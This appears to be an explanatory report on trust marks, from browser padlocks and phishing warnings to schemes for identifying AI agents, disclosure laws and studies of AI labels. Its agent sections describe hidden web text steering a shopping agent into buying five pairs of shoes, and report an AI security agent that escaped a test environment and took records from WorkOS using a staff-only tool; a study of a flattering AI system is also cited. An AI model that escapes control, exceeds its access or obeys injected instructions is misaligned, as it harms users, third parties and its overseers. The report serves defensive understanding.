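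In the next task the researchers replaced that picture with a notice about maintenance. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 logged in anyway. The study had excluded customers who didn't know about the picture, so *e*, the share who know to expect the mark, was close to 1. That makes the result an unusually direct measure of *s* × *w*, noticing and walking away, which came to 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08, compared with 0.4 in the first worked example. With so few people, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.25. The maintenance notice may have reassured some of them, but a fraudster could use one too.

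A later experiment tested whether signs of a secure connection make phishing more successful. In March 2018, Ma and colleagues sent a fake security alert to 266 members of a university's IT staff. Half of the links led to an HTTP copy of the university's login page and half to an HTTPS copy, both at illinois-abuse.com. Among recipients known to have opened the email, 72% of the HTTPS group visited the page, compared with 60% of the HTTP group. On the HTTPS page, 32 of 47 visitors (68%) entered a username and password, compared with 25 of 45 (56%) on the HTTP page.

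Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that more people fell for phishing when they saw signs of HTTPS. More did in this sample, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.17 for visits and 0.31 for passwords). The difference in visits also nearly vanishes among everyone who received the email, because fewer people in the HTTPS group appeared to open it. Of all recipients, 47 of 125 in the HTTPS group visited the page (38%), compared with 45 of 122 in the other group (37%). The corresponding figures for passwords are 26% and 20%. The experiment gives a reason to suspect that HTTPS helps phishers, but it was too small to show it.

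### Why answers and actions differ

The survey and the bank study seem to contradict each other. In the survey, most people who noticed that the padlock was missing said they would abandon their order, but the bank's customers logged in without it.

The survey asked people to judge a page, so the icon was one of the few things they had to look at. The bank's customers were trying to find the date of a transaction and had to get through the login page first. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen that fits this explanation, in which none of the 16 participants looked at the padlock when asked to browse normally. Ma and colleagues also summarise earlier studies as finding that people who are looking out for phishing often check such signs, while others typically ignore them.

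People who are concerned about security don't necessarily look for a sign of it. Schechter's team told some of the role-players that their character worried about his password being stolen, and all of those participants entered it even though the padlock was missing.

Survey respondents also lose nothing by abandoning an imaginary order, whereas someone who abandons a bank login still has a bill to pay. Familiarity probably widened the gap too, since the survey showed an unknown shop and the study used people's own bank. The survey is therefore good evidence of what people believe the padlock means, but its fall from 74% to 50% is a poor guide to how many would leave a real site without one. Thompson and colleagues also found that millions of Chrome users carried on as before when the EV label disappeared.

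Role-playing can distort results in the other direction, because people who are risking someone else's money may look more careless than they are. The bank's customers were more cautious with their own accounts than the role-players were, mainly when they reached a full-page warning.

### Chrome drops the padlock

For years, security training told people to look for the padlock. In June 2019 the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* that criminals were exploiting the trust this had built, and advised people not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon or "https" in its address. Yet the same notice described certificates as "third-party verification that a site is secure", which is the misunderstanding the criminals were using. It also advised people to check for wrong domains, such as .com where they would expect .gov, which is the same test fTLD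 recommends for .bank.

Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016, after research found that many users misunderstood it, but the later survey still found that only 11% of respondents understood it as Google intended. In May 2023, Google announced that the tune icon would replace the padlock in Chrome, starting with version 117 that September. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Chrome would remove it entirely.

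The Chromium Blog gives two main reasons for replacing the padlock with the tune icon. Over 95% of pages that Chrome loaded on Windows already used HTTPS, so encryption no longer needed a special sign. The padlock also suggested that a site was trustworthy, which the tune icon does not. The padlock still appears in the panel that opens when someone clicks the new icon, next to the text about the connection.

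The survey had suggested that the change might unsettle people, but 78% of the participants who had remarked on the missing padlock said they would continue once they saw the panel's statement that the connection was secure. Fewer people seemed likely to find the panel through the new icon. Asked where they would click to learn more about a site's safety, 50% chose the padlock and only 40% the tune icon. Yet when Google tried a neutral icon on real Chrome users, they opened the panel more often and showed no sign of confusion, so here too people's behaviour differed from their survey answers.

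Any site can still draw a padlock beside its checkout button, even though the padlock has been removed from the browser. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite Stebila's argument that this kind of misuse teaches people to ignore the real sign.

### Do people heed warnings?

Before it dropped the padlock, Chrome had started to mark unsafe pages rather than safe ones. By 2019 it had stopped labelling encrypted sites "Secure" and begun labelling plain HTTP pages "Not Secure".

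A browser warning doesn't rely on the customer noticing that something is missing. If larkmoor-accounts.com is on the browser's list of phishing sites, the browser covers the page with an alert, and the customer only has to decide what to do.

This works only if the warning interrupts the user. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Egelman and others in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails and then saw browser warnings. Phishing succeeded against 90% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that didn't block the page, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's blocking warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's blocking warning. A small "Not Secure" label has much the same weakness as a padlock, because people still have to look at it.

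In the last task of the bank study, a full-page warning about a certificate problem appeared before the login page. Of 57 people, 27 (47%) didn't log in, including 14 of the 22 (64%) who were using their own accounts. The changes came in a fixed order, so the two earlier ones may already have made people suspicious. Few participants had seen this kind of page before, which may also have made it more effective than it would be today.

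Akhawe and Felt measured how people respond to browser warnings in everyday use, with data that Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share on more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. People clicked through 9% to 23% of the phishing and malware warnings, with Firefox at the lower end and Chrome at the upper. Almost all of these warnings were correct, so they turned people away from a dangerous page at least three times in four.

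These figures allow a comparison between warnings and a positive mark. The share of frauds that warnings stop is roughly *d* × *h*, where *d* is the share of visits to fraudulent pages that the browser recognises in time and *h* is the share of warnings that people heed. In the first worked example, a mark stopped 2.4% of frauds. If *h* is 0.77, as for the least effective of these warnings, the browser would match that by recognising only about 3% of fraudulent visits (0.024 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.03). If it recognised half of them, warnings would stop about 38% of frauds. Warnings would also protect customers of organisations that had never adopted any mark.

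The weak point is *d*, because a new phishing page can catch victims before it reaches any list, and the lists are incomplete, as the FUNNULL names showed. People may also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. In the padlock survey, 6% of participants mentioned it as a reason to trust the shop. Far more relied on the padlock, but a phishing page that the browser hasn't caught yet benefits from this trust.

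### How warnings wear out

In the same 2013 data, people were far less careful with certificate warnings, clicking through 33% of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. A certificate error can mean that someone is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner set up the certificate wrongly, and browsers usually can't tell which. Someone who has seen several false alarms has some reason to ignore the next warning.

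Design may explain part of the difference between the two browsers. Bypassing a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Extra clicks can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome's phishing warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's and people still bypassed it more often. Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome repeated the warning every time. Someone who regularly used a badly configured site would therefore have added many bypassed warnings to Chrome's total but only one to Firefox's.

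More generally, Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. They also found signs that technically skilled people ignored warnings more, though they judged skill only by whether people used test versions of the browsers. Weinberger (2016) explains in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning to someone who believes it is false makes the browser less credible without making anyone safer. But if the browser remembers a decision for ever, one mistake becomes permanent. Weinberger's team found that eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember a decision.

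Better design has since made people more likely to heed warnings, according to Malkin and Egelman's *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018). They questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as a real warning appeared. They noted that there was still room to improve, and that earlier work had found many people didn't understand warnings.

### Chrome in 2026

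In October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks every user for permission before it opens a site over an unencrypted connection, unless they turn the setting off. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain why the "Not Secure" label wasn't enough. People may overlook it, and it never appears when an unencrypted address immediately redirects them to another page. By the time they see it, the connection has already exposed their data.

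The padlock's spread made the new warning practical. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, report that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020. When most pages lacked encryption, a browser that stopped people at each one would have been unusable. Browsers couldn't stop people over a missing EV label or .bank ending, because most honest sites don't have the label and most honest banks don't use the ending.

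Even with 98% of visits using HTTPS, warning about every unencrypted page would have interrupted one visit in fifty. Chrome therefore warns people about a site on their first visit, and again only if they have stayed away for at least two weeks. It also doesn't warn about local addresses such as those of home routers, which can't easily get certificates and which only someone on the same network could attack. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early data in which nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Google hasn't said how many people turn back when they see a warning.

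The new warning protects people from interception but not from impostors. If a fraudster gets a free certificate for larkmoor-accounts.com, the site will never trigger the warning, so a customer who follows a link to it depends on the separate phishing warning.

Warnings also put pressure on website owners. Before the October change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and expected them to switch in time. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, describes how Chrome will use the same pressure to retire an older type of cryptographic key, P-256. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a certificate authority's P-256 key. Site owners have just over three months to replace their certificates before visitors start seeing the warning.

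## How AI agents are identified today

Domain endings, certificates and padlocks tell visitors something about a website. When an AI agent does the browsing, the website also needs to know something about its visitor. People deal with agents directly too, for example when one answers a customer's complaint or telephones a restaurant. A mark on an agent could make any of four claims:

- This is an AI.
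- This company built it or runs it.
- This person or firm sent it.
- It has passed a safety check.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A fraudster's chatbot may admit that it is an AI. A well-known company's agent may be working for a thief who stole a customer's login. An agent with an honest maker and an honest user may still obey instructions an attacker hid in a web page.

### Signed web requests

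Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their user agent, a line of text in which a program names itself, and by the IP address their requests come from. Any program can copy another's user agent, and cloud companies share IP addresses among their customers and reassign them. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

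An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a set location on a domain it controls. Each request the agent sends to a website carries three extra lines. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third gives the web address where the site can find the public key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. If it matches, the site knows the request came from someone who holds the private key paired with the one published at that address.

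No authority issues this credential, and the site confirms only that whoever controls the address vouches for the key. A fraudster who owns larkmoor-accounts.com could publish a key there and sign all his agent's requests correctly. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their returning agents.

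The signature may cover only the name of the site, so somebody who captures a signed request could reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare doesn't check for reuse and suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

An operator cannot revoke a key immediately. If one is stolen, the operator can delete it from its published list, but a site that has saved a copy of the list will accept the key until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

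Most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. The EV label had the same weakness, because most honest sites didn't have it.

### Who signs, and who keeps the lists

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's browser service for agents sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. The security company DataDome found that few of the Muse agent's requests carried a signature (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

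Machines now make more than 57% of web requests, according to Rijo, but nobody seems to have published the share of agents' requests that carry a valid signature. There is therefore no adoption figure for agents to compare with the 18% of American banks that use .bank.

A signature is more useful when someone keeps a list of the signers worth admitting. Cloudflare's Verified Bots Program has accepted signatures since July 2025, and operators must first register their keys with Cloudflare. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category of "signed agents", which individual users direct instead of a single company. Websites protected by Cloudflare can use these categories to decide which visitors to let in. Cloudflare could also cut off an agent by removing it from a list, without waiting for the operator to withdraw its key.

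Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a standard file in which an operator can state its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate, along with its keys. Operators write these descriptions themselves, so somebody else still has to check them.

A site can recognise an agent's operator without knowing which user sent the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that see only the intermediary, not the person behind it. If one user of a popular agent abuses a shop, the shop's obvious remedy is to block the agent for everybody. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition plans to take the problem to the IETF, but hasn't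 named its members.

Telling users apart also makes them easier to track. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents will mean for the people they act for. Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie a key to an individual person, since sites could then use it to track that person.

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new systems will show a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

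### Card networks' schemes for agents that shop

Card networks now check agents before admitting them, which Web Bot Auth does not do. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a vendor's guide, says that Visa and Cloudflare announced the protocol on 14 October 2025 with twelve partners, including Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that an agent must first join a Visa programme, which vets it against standards for trust and reliability. Each approved agent then gets its own signing key.

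Of the schemes now in use, Visa's vetting comes closest to a safety check. How close it comes depends on what Visa tests, because "trust and reliability" could mean anything from checking a company's accounts to trying to trick its agent into a bad purchase.

In *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, Visa promises to help shops distinguish legitimate agents from "nefarious bots or web crawlers". Shops check each agent's signature against keys in Visa's directory, so Visa could presumably withdraw its approval of an agent by removing that agent's key.

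Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is building Web Bot Auth into its own scheme, Agent Pay, and that American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. The networks don't seem to have published how many purchases agents have made under these schemes.

AP2, an open payments protocol that Google announced in 2025, focuses on showing that a particular person sent the agent. The user signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, which the shop can keep as evidence in case the user later disputes the purchase. The first version covers purchases made while the user is present, and either the user or the shop can require an extra check before payment.

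### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose Maya wants running shoes for less than $120. She uses an assistant run by Pellwick, a company whose agent Visa has approved, and the assistant finds a pair at Tarn Footwear. (All three are invented.) A purchase under Visa's protocol would go roughly like this:

1. Maya opens Pellwick's app, where she has already stored her card, and describes what she wants.
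2. The agent requests a page from Tarn's website. It signs the request with a label showing that it is browsing, and the signature expires within minutes.
3. Tarn's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters Tarn's traffic, looks up the agent's public key in Visa's directory. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed from the request it received, and tests the signature against that text. The test fails if somebody has altered the signed details or copied the signature from a request to a different shop.
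4. The agent chooses a pair for $95. It sends a second signed request, labelled as a payment, with data that lets Tarn recognise Maya as a customer and charge her card.
5. Tarn verifies this signature too, and then sends the charge through the card network for approval as usual.
6. Pellwick's app tells Maya that her shoes are on the way.

Maya never sees a mark. Visa designed the protocol to change little of what shoppers see at checkout, and the exchange takes place between computers. This is the automatic checking described earlier, where nobody needs to know about the mark or notice when it is missing. If a criminal uses a program to impersonate Pellwick's agent, Tarn's server can reject it every time.

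The protocol mainly protects Tarn, though. Maya could still lose money in several ways:

- She might install a fake Pellwick app and type in her card number. The thieves could then spend her money at shops that don't ask for a signature.
- The agent might buy from a fake shop. The signature proves the agent's identity to the shop, but the agent has to judge the shop by other means, such as its address.
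- A page might contain hidden text that tells the agent to buy five pairs. The agent would sign that order as correctly as the one Maya wanted.

A $120 spending cap enforced by Maya's bank or card network would block the payment for the unwanted order, because five pairs would cost $475. Better signatures wouldn't help, since every signature was already valid. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders in public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation from the user, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. He also recommends that organisations check an agent's credentials, but relies on limits when an agent has none.

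This will happen often if agents work inside their users' own browsers. If Maya's assistant had controlled the browser on her laptop, Tarn might have seen only an ordinary logged-in customer.

### Signed agent descriptions in A2A

Agents also need to find and assess one another. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open technical projects. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that lists its name, provider, abilities and contact details. Another agent reads the card before giving it work.

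Since mid-2025 a provider has been able to sign an agent's A2A card, which lets readers detect any later change to it. Signing is optional. The provider also writes the card, so a signature shows that the holder of a particular key made the statements on it, not that they are true. A signed card might include the phrase "bank-grade security" without anyone having tested the agent. A2A mostly leaves readers to decide whose keys to trust and to find out when a provider has withdrawn one.

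### Registries that tie an agent to a domain name

Several projects use domain names to connect an agent to its owner. The simplest, DNS-AID, defines a pattern for records that a domain's holder can already publish. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in May after initial work by the network company Infoblox. A company that holds example.com could publish a record at _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com to show other programs how to reach its chatbot, as Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* explains. DNSSEC, the same signing standard that fTLD requires in .bank, protects the record against forgery. Nobody issues a credential, and the holder can withdraw the listing by deleting the record.

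Tools for agents are identified in a similar way. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its official registry lets a publisher list a tool under a domain name only after proving control of that domain. Publishers without a domain can use their account on the software site GitHub instead.

The Agent Name Service (ANS), which began at the domain seller GoDaddy, gives each agent a name that includes its version number, such as ans://v1.0.0.my-agent.example.com. The owner proves control of the domain through an automated test, and a registration authority then issues certificates for the agent. The authority records each change of status in a log that it can add to but not delete from. The Feedbagel news digest *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service (ANS)* notes that consulting the log is optional, so a program that skips it might not learn promptly that an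 agent has lost its registration.

The Linux Foundation made ANS one of its projects on 10 November 2026, with the support of eleven organisations. The specifications are still drafts. In June the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that ANS's sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*.

When the Linux Foundation first announced its plans for the Agent Name Service (ANS), CIO Dive reported that users would be able to verify whom an agent represents, what it may do, and whether its code and history have stayed the same. A test of domain control can't establish most of that. ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* shows a sample identity card with a tick beside the word "Identity" and, underneath, an explanation that the identity is "bound to a domain". Someone who read only the tick could easily think that ANS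 had checked who the owner was.

DNSid, from the registry company Identity Digital, is a narrower rival to ANS. The agent's owner publishes a single signed record under the agent's name to show who is responsible for it. Identity Digital moved the work into a new company, Known, in September 2026. DNSid is still a draft proposal at the IETF. Both schemes came from companies that earn money from domain names and would profit if every agent needed a domain name.

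CircleID's article uses a recent incident to explain why agents need such names. On 30 October 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment took a large batch of records from WorkOS, which makes login software. It used a tool meant for WorkOS's own sales staff. WorkOS learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read its public notice and got in touch.

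A signature might have saved WorkOS a week of investigation, since this researcher was willing to take responsibility. But the agent's owner would have had to set up signing beforehand, and the agent would have had to keep signing after it escaped. Someone who sends an agent to steal records has good reason to omit the signature or to sign with a newly bought domain.

### The bids for .agent

One applicant in ICANN's 2026 round wants to make an entry check part of the name itself. The Agent Community, a group with nearly 30,000 members, applied for .agent on 12 August. Nemethi (2026), in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, outlines the proposed rules:

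- Every .agent name would belong to an identified person or organisation that accepts responsibility for the agents using it.
- Anyone dealing with an agent could check from the name that somebody had accepted this responsibility. The holder's identity could stay private until there was a real need for it.
- A non-profit foundation would direct the registration policy, and the main commitments would become part of the registry's contract with ICANN.

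Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* compares the plan with .edu and .gov, and sums up what people should learn as "See .agent? Expect AI." The comparison is loose because .edu and .gov admit a small set of institutions that outsiders can look up, whereas .agent would admit anyone willing to identify themselves and accept responsibility. Its registry would need to reliably check the identities of strangers all over the world, which is closer to the job that GSA got wrong in Exeter than to matching a bank with its regulator's list. An honest but careless owner would also qualify, since the rule covers who answers for an agent and not how it behaves.

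The community may not win .agent. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* lists thirteen applicants for the domain, including a community applicant called Open Agent Registry, presumably the company behind this bid. Its rivals include the technology companies mentioned earlier and commercial registries such as XYZ. A winner that had not applied as a community would not have to restrict who could register, so .agent could end up as open as .xyz.

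An independent panel will score the community bid for .agent out of 16, and the bid needs 12 points to take priority over the others. Registration policies account for only two points. A bid could score zero on them and still win with 14, so priority wouldn't show that the check on registrants was strict. If the bid falls short, .agent will probably go to auction.

ICANN's evaluation usually takes 14 to 20 months, and longer for contested names, according to the Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*. Counting from August 2026, the evaluation would end in October 2027 at the earliest. ICANN is also accepting formal objections until 16 March 2027 (Guillon, 2026, *New gTLDs*).

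The Agent Community says that it would not limit verification to .agent names and that holders of other domains could meet the same standard. AID, its specification for finding an agent from a domain name, already works on ordinary domains.

### Which claims the schemes support

| Scheme | It is an AI | Who runs it | Who sent it | Safety check | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No, only that it is automated | Whoever controls a web address | No | No | Draft standard, in use |
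| Visa's protocol | Yes | An operator Visa has approved | Customer data from the agent | Vetting by Visa | In use |
| A2A agent card | Yes, by its own description | The provider's own statement | No | No | In use, signing optional |
| ANS | Yes, by registration | Whoever controls a domain | No | No | Drafts and sample software |
| DNSid | Yes, by its own record | Whoever controls a domain | No | No | Draft |
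| Community bid for .agent | Expected from the name | An identified, accountable party | No | No | Application |

The "who runs it" column has the most answers because signatures and domain names are good at showing that two requests come from the same source. The "safety check" column is nearly empty because a signature can't show that an agent is safe. That requires testing the agent's behaviour, and testing it again whenever its maker changes the model or its instructions.

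A website or another agent reads each credential in the table. Nothing in the table requires anyone to show a mark to a person, so whether people learn the result depends on the companies that run those websites and agents.

### Laws that require disclosure

The law is the main reason an agent might tell a person that it is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people are told, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used by law enforcement.

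This disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left this duty in place. The amendment also gave companies with existing systems until December 2026 to meet a separate requirement in the same article to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect.

Pellwick's agent would probably have nothing to disclose to Tarn while it browsed the website, because it wouldn't be dealing with a person. If it telephoned the shop to ask about sizes, the assistant who answered would have to be told that the caller was an AI. Article 50 wouldn't require the agent to add that Pellwick ran it or that Maya had sent it. The article also wouldn't stop a fraudster, who is already breaking more serious laws.

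California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, and one who does not intend to deceive does not have to disclose anything under the law.

Governments have done less about the other three claims. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. The paper is mostly about how organisations can identify and control agents working in their own systems, so it won't lead to a mark for the public soon.

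According to Flanagan, two existing working groups discussed how to identify agents at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. A third session, called AUDIT, considered how to trace whom an agent was acting for. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to explore a problem before deciding whether to form a working group on it.

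## What a visible mark on an AI agent can tell its user

Most agent credentials pass between computers without users seeing them. A company could still show users the result of a credential check, as a tick beside an assistant's name or a certificate on its start page. Researchers have begun to test labels like these on AI systems, though most have asked people how they would feel about hypothetical products.

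### Labels on imaginary products

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports a survey of 302 people, who said that a certification label would make them trust an AI system more and be more willing to use it. Labels had a similar effect in three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). The largest had 846 participants, who resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. They imagined that an AI system was screening their job application or recommending songs. Some saw a certificate and read that a panel of experts had checked the system against European criteria, while others read that it had no certificate.

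On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint, willingness to use the system averaged 4.04 with the certificate and 3.40 without it. The certificate therefore moved the average from slight reluctance to indifference. The effect was about the same for songs as for job applications. In a smaller experiment with 232 people recruited through social media, the same certificate raised willingness by about 2.5 points, compared with 0.6 in the larger one. Because the effect varied so much between samples, the experiments are a poor guide to how large it would be for a real product.

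Participants in the large experiment also rated a second system, which never had a certificate. People who had seen a certificate on the other system were 0.29 points less willing to use this one than people who had seen no certificates. If that happens in a real market, honest companies without a popular label will lose some customers until they get it.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) asked 100 people to rate fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Most of the products had a traffic-light label, with green, yellow or red for high, medium or low trustworthiness, and the rest had none. Trust and willingness to use a product rose with each level of labelled trustworthiness. People rated the unlabelled products about the same as the yellow ones, even though they had just seen labels on other products.

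A missing label hurt a product's rating in one experiment and left it at average in the other. One plausible reason is that de Almeida and colleagues told participants in writing that a system "has not received a certification label", while Pfeuffer left the label off, as an impostor would. The experiments also differ in other ways, which could explain the results instead.

Neither experiment tested whether people can spot a bad product. Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, so participants had little information except the label.

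A certificate made no measurable difference to how much money people would give an AI adviser to invest. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to give any part of it to an online bank's adviser to invest. One group had an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second had an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

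| | AI, no information | AI, certified | AI, mathematically verified | Certified human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |

The three AI advisers did not differ significantly in trust or in the amount people invested. With only about 130 people per adviser, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Judging from the spread of the answers, the certificate might have raised the average investment by as much as €10,000 or lowered it by about €5,000.

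People with the mathematically verified adviser felt they understood it better than people who had no information did, although the proof explained almost nothing about how it chose investments. Results mattered more than labels, and trust differed substantially between participants who then read that their investment had gained 10% a year and those who read that it had lost 3% a year.

### Labels on chatbots that people used

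In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot about a policy. Some were shown a label identifying it as an AI, along with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the labels and 12.6 points without them. Of the participants shown the labels, 97.8% remembered them correctly afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked them. The results rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

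Nearly everyone noticed the mark, but almost nobody responded to it. That may be reasonable, because learning that a speaker is an AI doesn't show that its arguments are bad. However, the chatbot persuaded people less when it came with a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them. The notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires may therefore inform people without making them harder to manipulate.

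A stronger label can lower people's trust in a chatbot without much effect on whether they follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter users and agree with them. One group saw no label, and three groups saw labels of increasing severity. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. Labels that disclosed the flattery, or its effect on people, lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice and no detectable effect on how well understood people felt.

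Browser warnings have a much better record, but the successful ones cover the page and make the user choose whether to continue, so they are harder to ignore than a label beside a conversation.

A certificate may also make people less watchful. OwnYourAI, a site that summarises research for companies, describes an experiment in which 644 people worked on a task with an AI system. Before starting, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). The extra trust faded with use, and an unreliable system lost more trust if it had a certificate. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Tausch and colleagues' conclusion that people respond more to results than to labels.

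Learning from results protects people only if they can see the results. Users will eventually find out that an AI assistant gives wrong answers, but they may never know that it secretly copies their messages.

Users may also follow advice even when they see that something is wrong. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), 15 people got advice about topics such as passwords and firewalls from two chatbots, one of them set up by the researchers to give bad advice. The title, apparently a participant's remark, suggests that some people followed advice they doubted. The experiment was too small to show how common this is, and it didn't test any mark.

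Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would matter most for agents, in which people use their own accounts or money and meet both a genuine agent with a verified name and an impostor without one. Most existing studies tested labels about a system's quality, not about who runs it. No experiment on AI labels is comparable to the Chrome experiment on the EV label.

### Fake assistants and tools

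Impostors have been copying well-known AI products. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that stole users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. The more popular one had over 600,000 users and Google's "Featured" badge. The badge is supposed to show that an extension follows best practices, according to CyberInsider.

According to SecurityWeek, both extensions were copies of a legitimate one from the company AITOPIA, with spying code added. They asked users' permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" but took entire conversations and sent them to the attackers every 30 minutes. OX Security reported them to Google on 29 December 2025. A day later both were still in Google's store, and the badge was still there. Neither is available there now.

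The badge didn't stop this fraud and may have helped it, though there's no way to tell how many of the 600,000 users paid attention to it. The badge was out of date if Google had checked an earlier, harmless version, and Google's check failed if it had covered the malicious version.

Other fakes have turned up since. eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* reports that the security company LayerX found 30 extensions posing as tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. In March 2026, DomainTools' *OpenAI Anti-Ads Malware* described a "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" in Google's store that copied users' conversations to a private chat channel.

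Programmers who connect agents to outside tools face a similar problem. Many of these tools come from npm, a public library of software packages. One package, postmark-mcp, appeared to let agents send email through the company Postmark, which had nothing to do with it. The publisher released 15 harmless versions, then in version 1.0.16 added code that secretly copied every email to an outside server. Programmers were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, according to Koi, the security company that discovered the code.

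Koi also found that the publisher was a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects. An identity check would probably have approved him. To catch him, someone would have had to check whether he worked for Postmark or inspect each new version. Postmark had not published an official version of this tool on npm for programmers to compare with his. The fake mayor of Exeter had a similar advantage, because the town had no .gov name.

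Official packages don't fully solve the problem. On npm, a name that begins with an organisation's prefix, such as @modelcontextprotocol/, belongs to that organisation. Two entries in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describe fake packages that took an official tool's name without its prefix. *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a fake of a database tool, and *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) describes a fake of a tool for GitHub. Both fakes sent details of a programmer's computer to their makers as soon as the programmer installed them.

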